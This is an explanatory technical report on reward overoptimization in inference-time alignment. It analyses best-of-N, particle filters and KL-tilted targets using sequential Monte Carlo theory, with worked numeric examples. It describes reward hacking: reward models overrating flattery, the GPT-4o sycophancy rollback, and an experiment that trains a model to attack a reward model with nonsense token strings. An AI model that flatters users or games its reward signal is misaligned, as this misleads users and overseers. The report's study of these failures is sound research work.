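# Reward overoptimization in inference-time alignment: what sequential Monte Carlo theory predicts

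## How a reward model steers a language model while it writes

Inference-time alignment methods improve a language model's responses while the model generates them, without changing its weights. A reward model scores the text, and the method keeps, drops or reweights it accordingly. This takes few resources to set up, and an operator can switch to a different reward model without retraining the language model. However, the scores are only estimates of quality, so a method that searches hard for high scores will find bad responses that the reward model overrates as well as good ones. Much of the theory that predicts when searching harder does more harm than good comes from sequential Monte Carlo, a family of statistical methods that approximate a distribution with weighted samples.

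### The base model and the two rewards

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens in turn, so a prompt determines a distribution p(y) over complete responses y. The model writes y in T steps. A step can be a single token or a longer block, such as one line of a calculation.

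The base model is the language model before any steering, and p is the reference for judging how far steering has gone. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) count a model as the base even if it has already been fine-tuned on human feedback.

The true reward is the quality the operator wants, for example a correct proof or an answer that people find helpful. The operator usually cannot measure it at generation time, and instead uses a proxy reward r(y), the score from a learned reward model.

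The standard recipe for training one starts from comparisons: people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual way of turning these choices into scores, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen over the other. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so the scale has no natural zero. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and train the model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices.

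The reward model can be wrong because its training labels are noisy and because it learns to reward features that merely accompany quality. On label noise, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two early projects in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. On learned biases, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one then leading a standard leaderboard. Their accuracy at picking the right answer fell by 22.6% on average when that answer opened with an admission of uncertainty. Length also biased the scores. An older model favored long answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalized long correct answers.

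### Reward overoptimization

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its early assessment, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that clicks can favour agreeable answers and that several changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Small-scale user tests before release had looked good.

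Reward overoptimization is the regime in which pushing the proxy reward higher lowers the true reward. For example, a thumbs-up is a decent proxy for a good answer because people tend to click it when an answer helps. But flattery also earns clicks, so once training optimizes for clicks strongly enough, more clicks no longer mean better answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the term in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* for an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Many papers call it "reward hacking". Overoptimization depends on the optimization pressure as well as the reward model, since the same scores can help under light pressure and do harm under heavy pressure.

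### Four ways to use the scores

Best-of-N is the simplest method. The base model writes N complete responses independently, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The reward model never has to score an unfinished response.

Reward-guided decoding works on one response at a time. At each step, it multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate continuation by a factor that depends on the reward model's score for the text so far with that continuation added. It then draws the next step from the adjusted probabilities.

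Particle filters, also known as sequential Monte Carlo methods, extend N partial responses, called particles, in parallel. Every so often the filter copies particles with high weights and drops those with low weights, so that later computation goes to the responses that look promising.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model during training. The language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. After training, generating each response takes no more compute than before.

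### The tilted target

Maximizing the score alone is a poor goal for steering. Korbak and colleagues point out that a model that only maximizes expected reward eventually puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response. This would happen even with a perfect reward model, and in practice it makes the text repetitive and less fluent.

The usual remedy is to charge a price for moving away from the base model. For any candidate distribution q over responses, the KL-regularized objective is

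(expected r under q) − β · KL(q‖p),

where KL(q‖p), the KL divergence, is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over responses drawn from q. The distribution that maximizes this objective has a simple form:

π(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The distribution π, called the tilted target, is the base distribution reweighted in favour of responses with a high proxy reward.

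Substituting the formula for π shows that the objective equals β log Z − β · KL(q‖π) for every q. The first term does not depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero when q = π and positive otherwise, so the best q is π. Any other q falls short of the maximum by β · KL(q‖π).

Work on language models largely rediscovered this result, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), which traces it through the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and through control theory in the 2000s. The result also doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the same objective covers training on human preferences and training on automatically checked answers.

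The parameter β sets how much reward justifies a given departure from the base model. The target returns to p as β grows and concentrates on the top-scoring responses as β shrinks towards zero, so a smaller β means stronger steering. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward model's scores. Some papers, such as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026), multiply the reward by β instead of dividing by it, so in those papers a larger β means stronger steering.

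*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a tilted target that multiplies p(y) by the reward itself instead of an exponential of the reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this target is the base model's distribution conditioned on the answer being correct.

The target is easy to write down but hard to sample from, because Z is a sum over every response the model could write. Korbak and colleagues describe RLHF and generation-time methods as two ways to reach this target. RLHF fits a new set of weights to it, while generation-time methods try to draw samples from it without changing the weights. Best-of-N fits this description only loosely, because it has no β and instead uses N to set how strongly it optimizes for reward.

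### Measuring the distance from the base model

A made-up example with three possible responses shows what β does and how the common distance measures differ. Someone asks a chatbot about a business plan. The base model gives a vague answer 60% of the time, a useful critique 38% of the time and pure flattery 2% of the time. The true reward is 1 for the critique and 0 for the other two, so the average true reward equals the share of critiques. The reward model correctly scores the vague answer 0 and the critique 1, but it scores the flattery 2 instead of 0.

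| β | Vague | Critique (= true reward) | Flattery | Mean proxy reward | KL | Chi-squared | Total variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none (base model) | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 1.11 | 0.71 | 3.0 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.73 | 2.52 | 26.3 | 0.72 |

The mean proxy reward rises with each row of the table. The true reward rises from 0.38 to 0.62 and then drops to 0.26. Somewhere between β = 0.5 and β = 0.25, steering starts to give a lower true reward than no steering.

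The importance weight of a response y is π(y)/p(y), its probability under the target divided by its probability under the base model. Weighting samples from the base model by this ratio lets them stand in for samples from the target. At β = 0.5 the weights are 0.22 for the vague answer, 1.64 for the critique and 12.1 for the flattery. Among 100 responses from the base model, about 60 are vague, 38 are critiques and 2 are flattery. After weighting, the critiques make up 62% of the total and the flattery 24%, matching the target probabilities in the table. Z is unknown in practice, but it divides every weight equally and cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to one. The method's weakness is that its estimate can depend heavily on a few samples, as it does here on the two flattering responses.

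The three distance measures treat these ratios differently. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratios, in nats, so a large ratio counts for relatively little. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, so it can never exceed 1. At β = 0.5, the event with the largest gap is "the answer is vague", which has probability 0.60 under one distribution and 0.13 under the other.

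Chi-squared divergence is the average of (π(y)/p(y) − 1)² over responses from the base model. Because it squares the ratios, a rare response with a huge weight can dominate it. When β falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the KL divergence grows by a factor of 3.5 and the chi-squared divergence by a factor of almost 9. Huang and colleagues include a factor of ½ in their definition, but Golowich and colleagues do not, and this report also leaves it out.

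That sensitivity to rare responses is useful because those are where reward models fail. Developers typically know a reward model's error on ordinary output from the base model. Huang and colleagues rely on an inequality showing that the average error after steering is at most the root-mean-square error on base responses times √(1 + chi-squared). In the example, the root-mean-square error on base responses is only 0.28 because flattery is rare. At β = 0.5, the limit is 0.57 and the average error is 0.49. At β = 0.25, the limit is 1.48 and the average error is 1.47, so the error can nearly reach the limit.

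### Scoring unfinished responses

Reward-guided decoding and particle filters need to score a response before it is complete. The ideal score is the value function V, which is the expected final reward if the base model completes the response. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, describe it as a look-ahead evaluator that averages over all possible continuations. If V were known exactly, an algorithm could pick each next step with probability proportional to p(next step given the text so far) × V(text including that step), and the finished responses would follow the tilted target exactly.

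The quantity that V averages has to match the target. For a target that multiplies p by the reward, V is the expected reward. For the exponential target, *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) defines V as the expected value of exp(r/β), which can rank openings differently than the expected reward does. Suppose one opening always leads to a final score of 1, and another leads to 0 or 2 with equal chance. Both have an expected score of 1, but at β = 0.5 the expected value of exp(r/β) is 7.4 for the first and 27.8 for the second.

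Nobody can compute V exactly for a real language model because there are too many possible continuations. A process reward model (PRM) is a learned approximation of V. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes the common way to make training labels for tasks with checkable answers, which is to have the language model complete an unfinished solution several times and use the fraction of correct completions as the label.

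The term "process reward model" (PRM) also has a second meaning. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reserves it for a model that judges whether the current step is correct, and uses "value model" for one that predicts eventual success. The two can disagree, because every line of a half-finished proof may be valid even though the approach will fail, and a model may recover from a mistake. The theory of particle filters requires the prediction of success, so anyone using an off-the-shelf PRM should check which of the two its developers trained it to give.

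Most experiments on these methods use small open models. Golowich and colleagues, for instance, run their mathematics tests on a base model with about one billion parameters, guided by a PRM with seven billion. Scores from experiments this small are useful for comparing methods on the same base model, but they are not state of the art.

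## Telling a wrong target from a poor sample of it

A steered response can be bad because the tilted target puts too much probability on bad responses, or because the method fails to sample accurately from the target. Target error is the loss caused by using a target built from the wrong reward. Sampling error is the distance between the distribution of the method's outputs and the target. More computation reduces only sampling error, so if the target is bad, it brings the outputs closer to a bad distribution.

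For a fixed β, let π be the tilted target that uses the proxy reward, π* the one that would use the true reward r*, and q the distribution of what the method actually outputs. The shortfall in true reward splits into two parts:

E_π*[r*] − E_q[r*] = (E_π*[r*] − E_π[r*]) + (E_π[r*] − E_q[r*]).

The first bracket is the target error, which no amount of sampling changes. The second bracket is the effect of sampling error on the true reward. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, its size is at most the total variation distance between q and π. It can be negative, which means that sampling error raised the true reward.

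### What more samples do to each error

Both errors appear in the earlier business-plan example, where the reward model scores flattery 2 although its true reward is 0. With β = 0.25, the strongly tilted target gives flattery 74% of the probability. A simple way to approximate this target is soft best-of-N, one of the methods analyzed in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025). Unlike best-of-N, it picks one of the N responses at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β). With N = 1 it samples from the base model, and as N grows its output distribution approaches the tilted target.

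| N | Mean proxy reward | True reward | Total variation from target | True reward if the model scored flattery 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1.14 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1.62 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 1.72 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

The last column has negligible target error, so more samples only help. With the faulty reward model, the answers are best at N = 10, where the method is still far from its target. Ten samples include flattery only 18% of the time, so the method usually chooses between vague answers and critiques, which the reward model ranks correctly. With a hundred samples, the chance of including flattery rises to 87%. At N = 1,000, the sampling is almost perfect, but the answers are worse than with no steering.

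If a steered model performs poorly, one can test whether the target is wrong or poorly sampled by holding β fixed, increasing N, and having people or a trusted checker grade a sample of the outputs. If the grades and the proxy reward are both still rising, sampling error is the main problem and more computation is worthwhile. If the grades fall while the proxy reward levels off, the target is wrong.

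### What particle-filter theory takes as given

The theorems on sequential Monte Carlo bound the distance between the sampler's output distribution and the target distribution. Golowich and colleagues let the PRM be wrong about unfinished responses, but they require its score for a finished response to equal the true reward, so the target itself is correct. If an operator uses a proxy for the final score, the theorems still hold, but for a target built from the proxy.

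Zhu and Lu define their target through a utility function on finished responses, which they say can be a human preference model or an automatic check. Their theorems treat the final score as correct by definition and only the intermediate scores as approximate. They measure the error in those intermediate scores with the Bellman error, which is how far a PRM's score for a prefix is from the average of its scores one step later. If a PRM perfectly predicts the final scores of a reward model that gives flattery high scores, its Bellman error is zero, and a particle filter that uses it will efficiently produce flattering responses.

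A claim about overoptimization therefore also needs an account of how the true reward under the target changes as the tilt gets stronger or the reward model gets worse. If the target has a true reward of 0.26, and a theorem puts the output within 0.01 of the target, the output's true reward lies between 0.25 and 0.27.

In some tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers, a checker can supply the true reward. Even then, a method's distance from the target can be a misleading measure of its quality. If the target spreads its probability evenly over ten correct solutions, a method that always writes the same one is always right, even though its total variation distance from the target is 0.9.

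On ten problems from the Math500 benchmark, Golowich and colleagues sharpened or flattened the scores of a process reward model (PRM) and estimated how far the resulting intermediate targets were from the ideal ones. Larger divergence often went with higher accuracy, the opposite of what their theory led them to expect. They suspect that sharper scores are better at eliminating wrong partial solutions but miss some correct ones. The experiment also departed from the theorem's setting because a learned PRM scored the finished solutions too during generation.

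### Independent noise wastes effort but does no harm

The simplest faulty reward model adds random noise to the true reward. Suppose the true reward r* of base responses is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy is r = r* + e, where the noise e is independent of r* and normal with mean 0 and variance s².

Suppose we tilt the base distribution by exp(λr), where λ = 1/β. Since exp(λr) = exp(λr*) · exp(λe), the tilt acts on the true reward and the noise separately. Tilting a normal distribution with variance σ² by exp(λx) raises its mean by λσ² and does not change its variance. So the mean true reward rises by λ, the mean noise by λs², and the mean proxy reward by λ(1 + s²). The KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the base model is λ²(1 + s²)/2.

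With a KL budget of K nats, the true gain is √(2K/(1 + s²)) and the proxy gain is √(2K(1 + s²)). At 2 nats this gives:

| Noise variance s² | True gain | Proxy gain | Share of proxy gain that is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 4.47 | 20% |

Worse reward models produce larger proxy gains, so a large increase in proxy reward is not evidence that steering works. But the true reward never falls, and quadrupling the budget doubles the true gain in every row.

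That conclusion doesn't depend on the normal distribution. If the noise is independent of the true reward and exp(λe) has a finite average, that factor drops out of the distribution of r*. This leaves the true reward's distribution tilted by exp(λr*), and its mean can only rise with λ. With independent normal noise, a response with proxy score r has an expected true reward of r/(1 + s²), so true reward should keep rising with the score. The curves Gao and colleagues measured turned down, so they concluded that some other kind of error was involved.

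If the proxy's error and the true reward are jointly normal, correlation between them can't make the mean true reward rise and then fall as steering gets stronger. The tilt moves that mean by λ(a + c), where a is the variance of the true reward and c is its covariance with the error, so the mean changes linearly with λ. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, found that selecting for an ever higher proxy raises the true reward without limit if the true reward has a larger variance than the error. This is because a + c is always positive under that condition. If a + c is negative, which requires the error to have the larger variance, steering lowers the true reward from the first step.

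Majka and El-Mhamdi also found that among responses above a very high proxy threshold, the correlation between proxy and true reward shrinks towards zero even while the true reward keeps rising. They call this benign Goodhart. An operator who checks only whether the reward model ranks its top picks correctly could therefore stop optimizing too early.

### One overrated response in a thousand

A downturn appears if the reward model greatly overrates even a few bad responses. Suppose the noisy proxy still has s² = 1, but 1 in 1,000 base responses has a proxy score of 8 and a true reward of −1. Ordinary responses almost never score that high, so best-of-N almost always returns an overrated response when its samples include one.

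| N | Chance of at least one overrated response | True reward with noise only | True reward with overrated responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 2.72 | −1.00 |

A pilot with N = 10 would barely show the problem. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary output would not reveal it either, since the model is no worse than before on 99.9% of responses.

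Overoptimization sets in sooner with the exponential tilt. At λ = 0.5, overrated responses make up 4% of the target and the mean true reward is 0.44. At λ = 1, the tilt weights an overrated response about 1,000 times as heavily as an average ordinary one, so overrated responses make up about half of the target and the mean true reward falls to −0.05. The highest mean true reward the tilt reaches at any λ is just under 0.5, compared with about 1.5 for best-of-N.

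The two methods differ so much because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores. Whatever the scores are, it can make a given kind of response at most N times as likely as under the base model. The tilt instead weights each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If the overrated responses scored 80 instead of 8, the best-of-N table would stay the same, but the tilt would give them half of the total probability at λ ≈ 0.09.

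Khalaf and colleagues produced this kind of downturn with a real language model. They generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. As N grew, the true reward under best-of-N rose and then fell. In one version, the reversal covered only the top 5% of responses, and a well-tuned soft best-of-N beat ordinary best-of-N by about 10% from roughly N = 50 onward. At N = 50, the highest-scoring sample comes from that top 5%, where the proxy is wrong, 92% of the time.

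They also state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the true reward under best-of-N either moves in one direction or turns exactly once as N grows, which is too strong as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles of proxy score and for the top one in a million, and 0 for all others. Best-of-N then succeeds 10% of the time at N = 1, 95% at N = 40, 1% at N = 10,000 and almost always at N = 10 million. The curve has at most one peak if the average true reward rises and then falls as the proxy score increases, as it does in the 1-in-1,000 example. That shape is plausible for a learned reward model, but it is still an assumption.

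### Heavy-tailed errors

Independent noise is harmless under the tilt only if the average of exp(λe) is finite. That average is infinite when the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every t > 0. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that if the base model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, a distribution can have an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model, and so incur almost no KL penalty.

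Suppose a base model's response scores above t with probability 1/t³. A modified model that gives a response scoring above 1,000 one time in a hundred, and otherwise behaves like the base model, raises the mean proxy reward by at least 10 with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. If it instead gives a response scoring above a million one time in 100,000, the mean still rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the tail probability were exp(−t), the KL divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases.

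In the versions with a small KL divergence, nearly all responses are the same as before, so the true reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this combination of a huge proxy reward, a tiny KL divergence and no real improvement. The tilted target does not exist here because its normalizing constant Z is infinite for every β. For a real language model, Z is finite because the limited context length allows only finitely many responses. The result still matters in practice if a heavy-tailed distribution describes the scores well over the range the method can reach.

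The same problem can occur without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also considered selecting responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, assuming that the proxy's error is independent of the true reward. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, the mean true reward of the selected responses returns to the base level as the threshold rises, because an extreme score is then almost always due to an extreme error. If the error is sufficiently light-tailed and the true reward has no upper bound, the mean true reward grows without limit.

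To check which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by less than 0.03. They could not search every sequence, but they found no tails heavy enough to cause the catastrophe.

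Independent light-tailed error should not produce a downturn, yet Gao and colleagues measured one. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, as they do in the 1-in-1,000 example. They also give a case where optimization fails even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. The true reward is normal with variance 1. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 get noise with variance 4, and all others get an exact score. A proxy score of 10 then almost always belongs to a mediocre response with large positive noise. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the true reward as 0, but it is 1, because the better of the mediocre responses need less noise to reach a high score. The true reward still stops improving, however high the threshold.

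El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Heavy-tailed independent error brings the true reward back to the base level. The true reward falls below that level only if the errors fall mainly on bad responses. Majka and El-Mhamdi built an example of this with a true reward that is never negative and averages 1, and an error that tends to be large when the true reward is small. Among responses whose error exceeds ten times its minimum, the true reward averages 0.01 for one setting of the tail and 0.001 for a lighter one. As the proxy threshold rises, the true reward of the selected responses goes to zero, faster with the lighter tail. To judge the danger, an operator therefore has to know which responses the reward model overrates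 as well as the tail of its scores.

### Limiting the pull of extreme scores

One remedy is to keep extreme scores from counting so much. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, though clipping does its own damage where real outcomes are heavy-tailed, as in stock trading. Another remedy is to change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α > 1, which punishes large probability ratios more severely. At α = 2 it equals log(1 + chi-squared). The best distribution under a limit on this divergence weights each base response by

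max(r − t, 0)^(1/(α − 1)),

where the limit determines the threshold t. At α = 2 the weight grows only linearly with the score.

In the 1-in-1,000 example, this linear weighting reaches a true reward of about 1.3 at t = 2, far better than the exponential tilt's 0.5. The true reward still falls when t is raised further, to 0.88 at t = 3. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget caps the proxy gain for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, but this cap does not guarantee a minimum true reward.

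In their experiments, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model and evaluated it with a stronger reward model. They made the training scores heavy-tailed by raising their magnitude to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which preserves the ranking. With a KL penalty, the score from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties, it rose and levelled off. This may be partly because the Rényi penalties were stronger, since the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence and they gave both penalties the same coefficient.

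Heavy tails can also arise without anyone reshaping the scores. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model with raw token sequences, including nonsense that can earn very high scores. Under the KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail, and the score from a separate judge rose and then fell. The attack bypassed normal text and left out the prompt, so it shows what strong optimization can find. Sampling from an ordinary base model would rarely produce such strings.

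Zhang and colleagues also conclude that best-of-N does not suffer severe catastrophic Goodhart, because its Rényi divergence grows only like log N, which limits its proxy gain. This holds for the proxy reward, but best-of-N can still lose its gain in true reward. Best-of-N amounts to selecting responses above a random proxy threshold that rises with N, so the threshold result of Kwa and colleagues applies. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a much heavier tail, the average true reward of best-of-N responses eventually falls back to that of a single draw from the base model, even though best-of-N generates N responses for each one it returns.

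## Choosing how many responses to draw in best-of-n

Best-of-N has one setting, N, which determines both the amount of computation and the strength of selection. Drawing more responses therefore also means selecting more strongly for whatever the reward model overrates. Theory gives a rough idea of how large N should be, and several newer methods let operators set the strength of selection separately from the amount of computation.

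### How far best-of-N moves the model

Rank all possible responses to a prompt by proxy score, and let u be a response's percentile on a scale from 0 to 1. If no two responses tie and no single response is likely, u is uniform under the base model, and the highest of N draws has density N·u^(N−1). This is also the importance weight of a response at percentile u, so the KL divergence from the base model is the average of log N + (N − 1)·log u over the selected responses. There log u averages −1/N, which gives

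KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. Many earlier papers had treated it as exact. If the base model has two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 nats at N = 1,000. The true divergence levels off because, once the top-scoring response is almost certain to be among the draws, extra draws barely change which response is selected.

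The formula is off by at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability that two independent base responses are identical. If that probability is one in a billion, the error at N = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats, so the formula is safe for long, free-form answers. It is poor for short factual answers. When Beirami and colleagues asked a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for the capital of France, the formula clearly overstated the divergence at about 20 samples. For such prompts, they use the base model's probability of the selected response to estimate the divergence. If N draws almost always include that response, the estimate is minus the logarithm of its probability.

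*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to reward models that give several responses the same score. The bound is exact if every response has its own score and the scores vary continuously. The same argument bounds the chi-squared divergence by (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), which is roughly N/2.

| N | KL, at most (nats) | Chi-squared, at most | Win rate over the base model by proxy score, at most |
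| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.3 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 7.3 | 94% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 49 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 | 99.9% |
| 8,192 | 8.01 | 4,095 | 99.99% |

The win rates come from the N/(N + 1) bound in Beirami and colleagues' paper, and they measure only how often the reward model scores the selected response higher. At N = 8,192, the chi-squared divergence is 4,095, which allows the reward model's average error on selected responses to reach 64 times its root-mean-square error on ordinary ones, even though the KL divergence looks moderate.

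The proxy reward rises slowly as N grows. Mroueh showed that if the scores of base responses have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average gain is at most σ√(2·KL). At N = 100, this limit is 2.7σ, and normally distributed scores gain 2.5σ. At N = 1,000, the limit is 3.4σ and the gain is 3.2σ, so ten times the computation adds about 0.7σ. Gains in the true reward have an upper bound of the same form, but this bound doesn't rule out a decrease.

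Instead of fixing N, one can keep drawing until a response scores above a threshold. If a fraction w of base responses pass, this takes 1/w draws on average, and the KL divergence is log(1/w). With an average of 100 draws, the divergence is 4.6 nats and the win rate by proxy score is 99.5%, compared with 3.6 nats and 99.0% for best-of-100. Beirami and colleagues note that this rule gets more reward from the same computation but has a worse trade-off between reward and divergence. The extra optimization pressure is a disadvantage when the reward model is unreliable.

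### Why the best N is finite

Huang and colleagues bound how far best-of-N falls short of a benchmark distribution b that the operator would like to match. A natural benchmark for a mathematics problem is the base model's own distribution restricted to correct answers. Two quantities determine the bound if both rewards lie between 0 and 1:

- The coverage C is the average of b(y)/p(y) over responses drawn from b, which equals one plus the chi-squared divergence. If the base model is right 10% of the time and b is its distribution over correct answers, C is 10.
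- The reward error ε is the root-mean-square difference between the proxy and the true reward on base responses.

Apart from constant factors, and once N is somewhat larger than C·log(1/ε), the shortfall in true reward is at most

C·log(1/ε)/N + ε√N.

The first term measures the risk that the N draws contain nothing as good as the benchmark. To derive it, Huang and colleagues imagine an idealized sampler that knows b and uses the same N draws. It accepts each response y with probability b(y)/(M·p(y)), or with certainty if that ratio exceeds 1. This sampler underrepresents responses with b(y)/p(y) above M, which make up at most C/M of the benchmark. It also rejects all N draws with probability about exp(−N/M). Setting M = N/log(1/ε) makes the probability of rejecting every draw about ε and the underrepresented share at most C·log(1/ε)/N. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring of the same N responses,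 so its proxy reward is at least as high as the idealized sampler's.

The second term comes from the proxy's error. Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as it was under the base model, so the proxy's mean squared error on the selected responses is at most Nε², and its average error is at most ε√N.

The table evaluates the bound for C = 10 with every hidden constant set to 1.

| N | Bound at ε = 0.01 | Bound at ε = 0.03 |
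| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 176 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 440 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| 8,192 | 0.91 | more than 1 |

The bound is lowest at N = (2C·log(1/ε)/ε)^(2/3), which is about 440 at ε = 0.01 and about 176 at ε = 0.03. A less accurate reward model therefore calls for fewer samples, and its guarantee is still weaker. At ε = 0.1 the bound is above 1 even at its lowest, so it guarantees nothing. Since the actual constants are unknown, these numbers only illustrate how the best N depends on C and ε and are not recommended settings.

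### How much the worst case matters

For some reward models, the shortfall does grow with N as the second term does. Suppose a fraction 1/N of base responses are overrated by ε√N, just enough to rank them above all the others. The root-mean-square error is then ε, and best-of-N returns an overrated response 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that for any N there is a task on which the shortfall is at least about ε√N, up to logarithmic factors, even though C stays small.

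They also prove that for any N, best-of-N has a shortfall of at least about ε^(2/3) on some task with small coverage. For C of at least 16, no method that uses only proxy scores can guarantee a shortfall below ¼·ε√C. The relative gap between the two rates grows as reward models improve. Cutting ε by a factor of 1,000 could in principle cut the shortfall by the same factor, but the guarantee for best-of-N improves only about a hundredfold.

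These results assume the operator knows C and ε but not where the reward model's errors fall. The best N for a particular task can be very different. Suppose the base model is right 10% of the time, and one response in 10,000 is wrong but scores narrowly above every correct answer. The reward model makes no other mistakes. Then C is 10 and ε is about 0.01, as in the first column of the table, but the best N is about 65. Best-of-N succeeds 99% of the time at that N, 96% at N = 440, and 44% at N = 8,192.

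So few samples are enough here because all correct answers have the same ratio b(y)/p(y), which is 10. Huang and colleagues call the largest value of this ratio the uniform coverage, C∞. If N is at least C∞, the shortfall is at most

exp(−N/C∞) + ε√N,

again up to constants. The chance of missing a good response now falls exponentially with N, so the operator can stop much sooner. With C∞ = 10 and constants of 1, the best N is about 50 at ε = 0.01 and 37 at ε = 0.03, with bounds of 0.08 and 0.21. At this N, best-of-N matches the best possible dependence on ε, apart from a logarithmic factor.

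C∞ is usually much larger than C. If the benchmark gives a certain response one time in 1,000 and the base model gives it one time in a million, that response adds only 1 to C but raises C∞ to at least 1,000. Such benchmarks arise when quality comes in degrees and the best responses are rare. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the simplest reading of the theory is that the number of draws should be a few times the inverse of the base model's estimated success rate. If the model succeeds 10% of the time, 50 draws have a 99.5% chance of including at least one correct response, so further draws mostly give the reward model more chances to err.

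### Separating the strength of selection from N

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, that sets the strength of selection with a parameter β and uses N only for sampling accuracy. Its target is the distribution q that maximizes

(expected r under q) − (β/2) · (chi-squared divergence of q from p).

The solution is

π(y) = p(y) · max((r(y) − λ)/β, 0),

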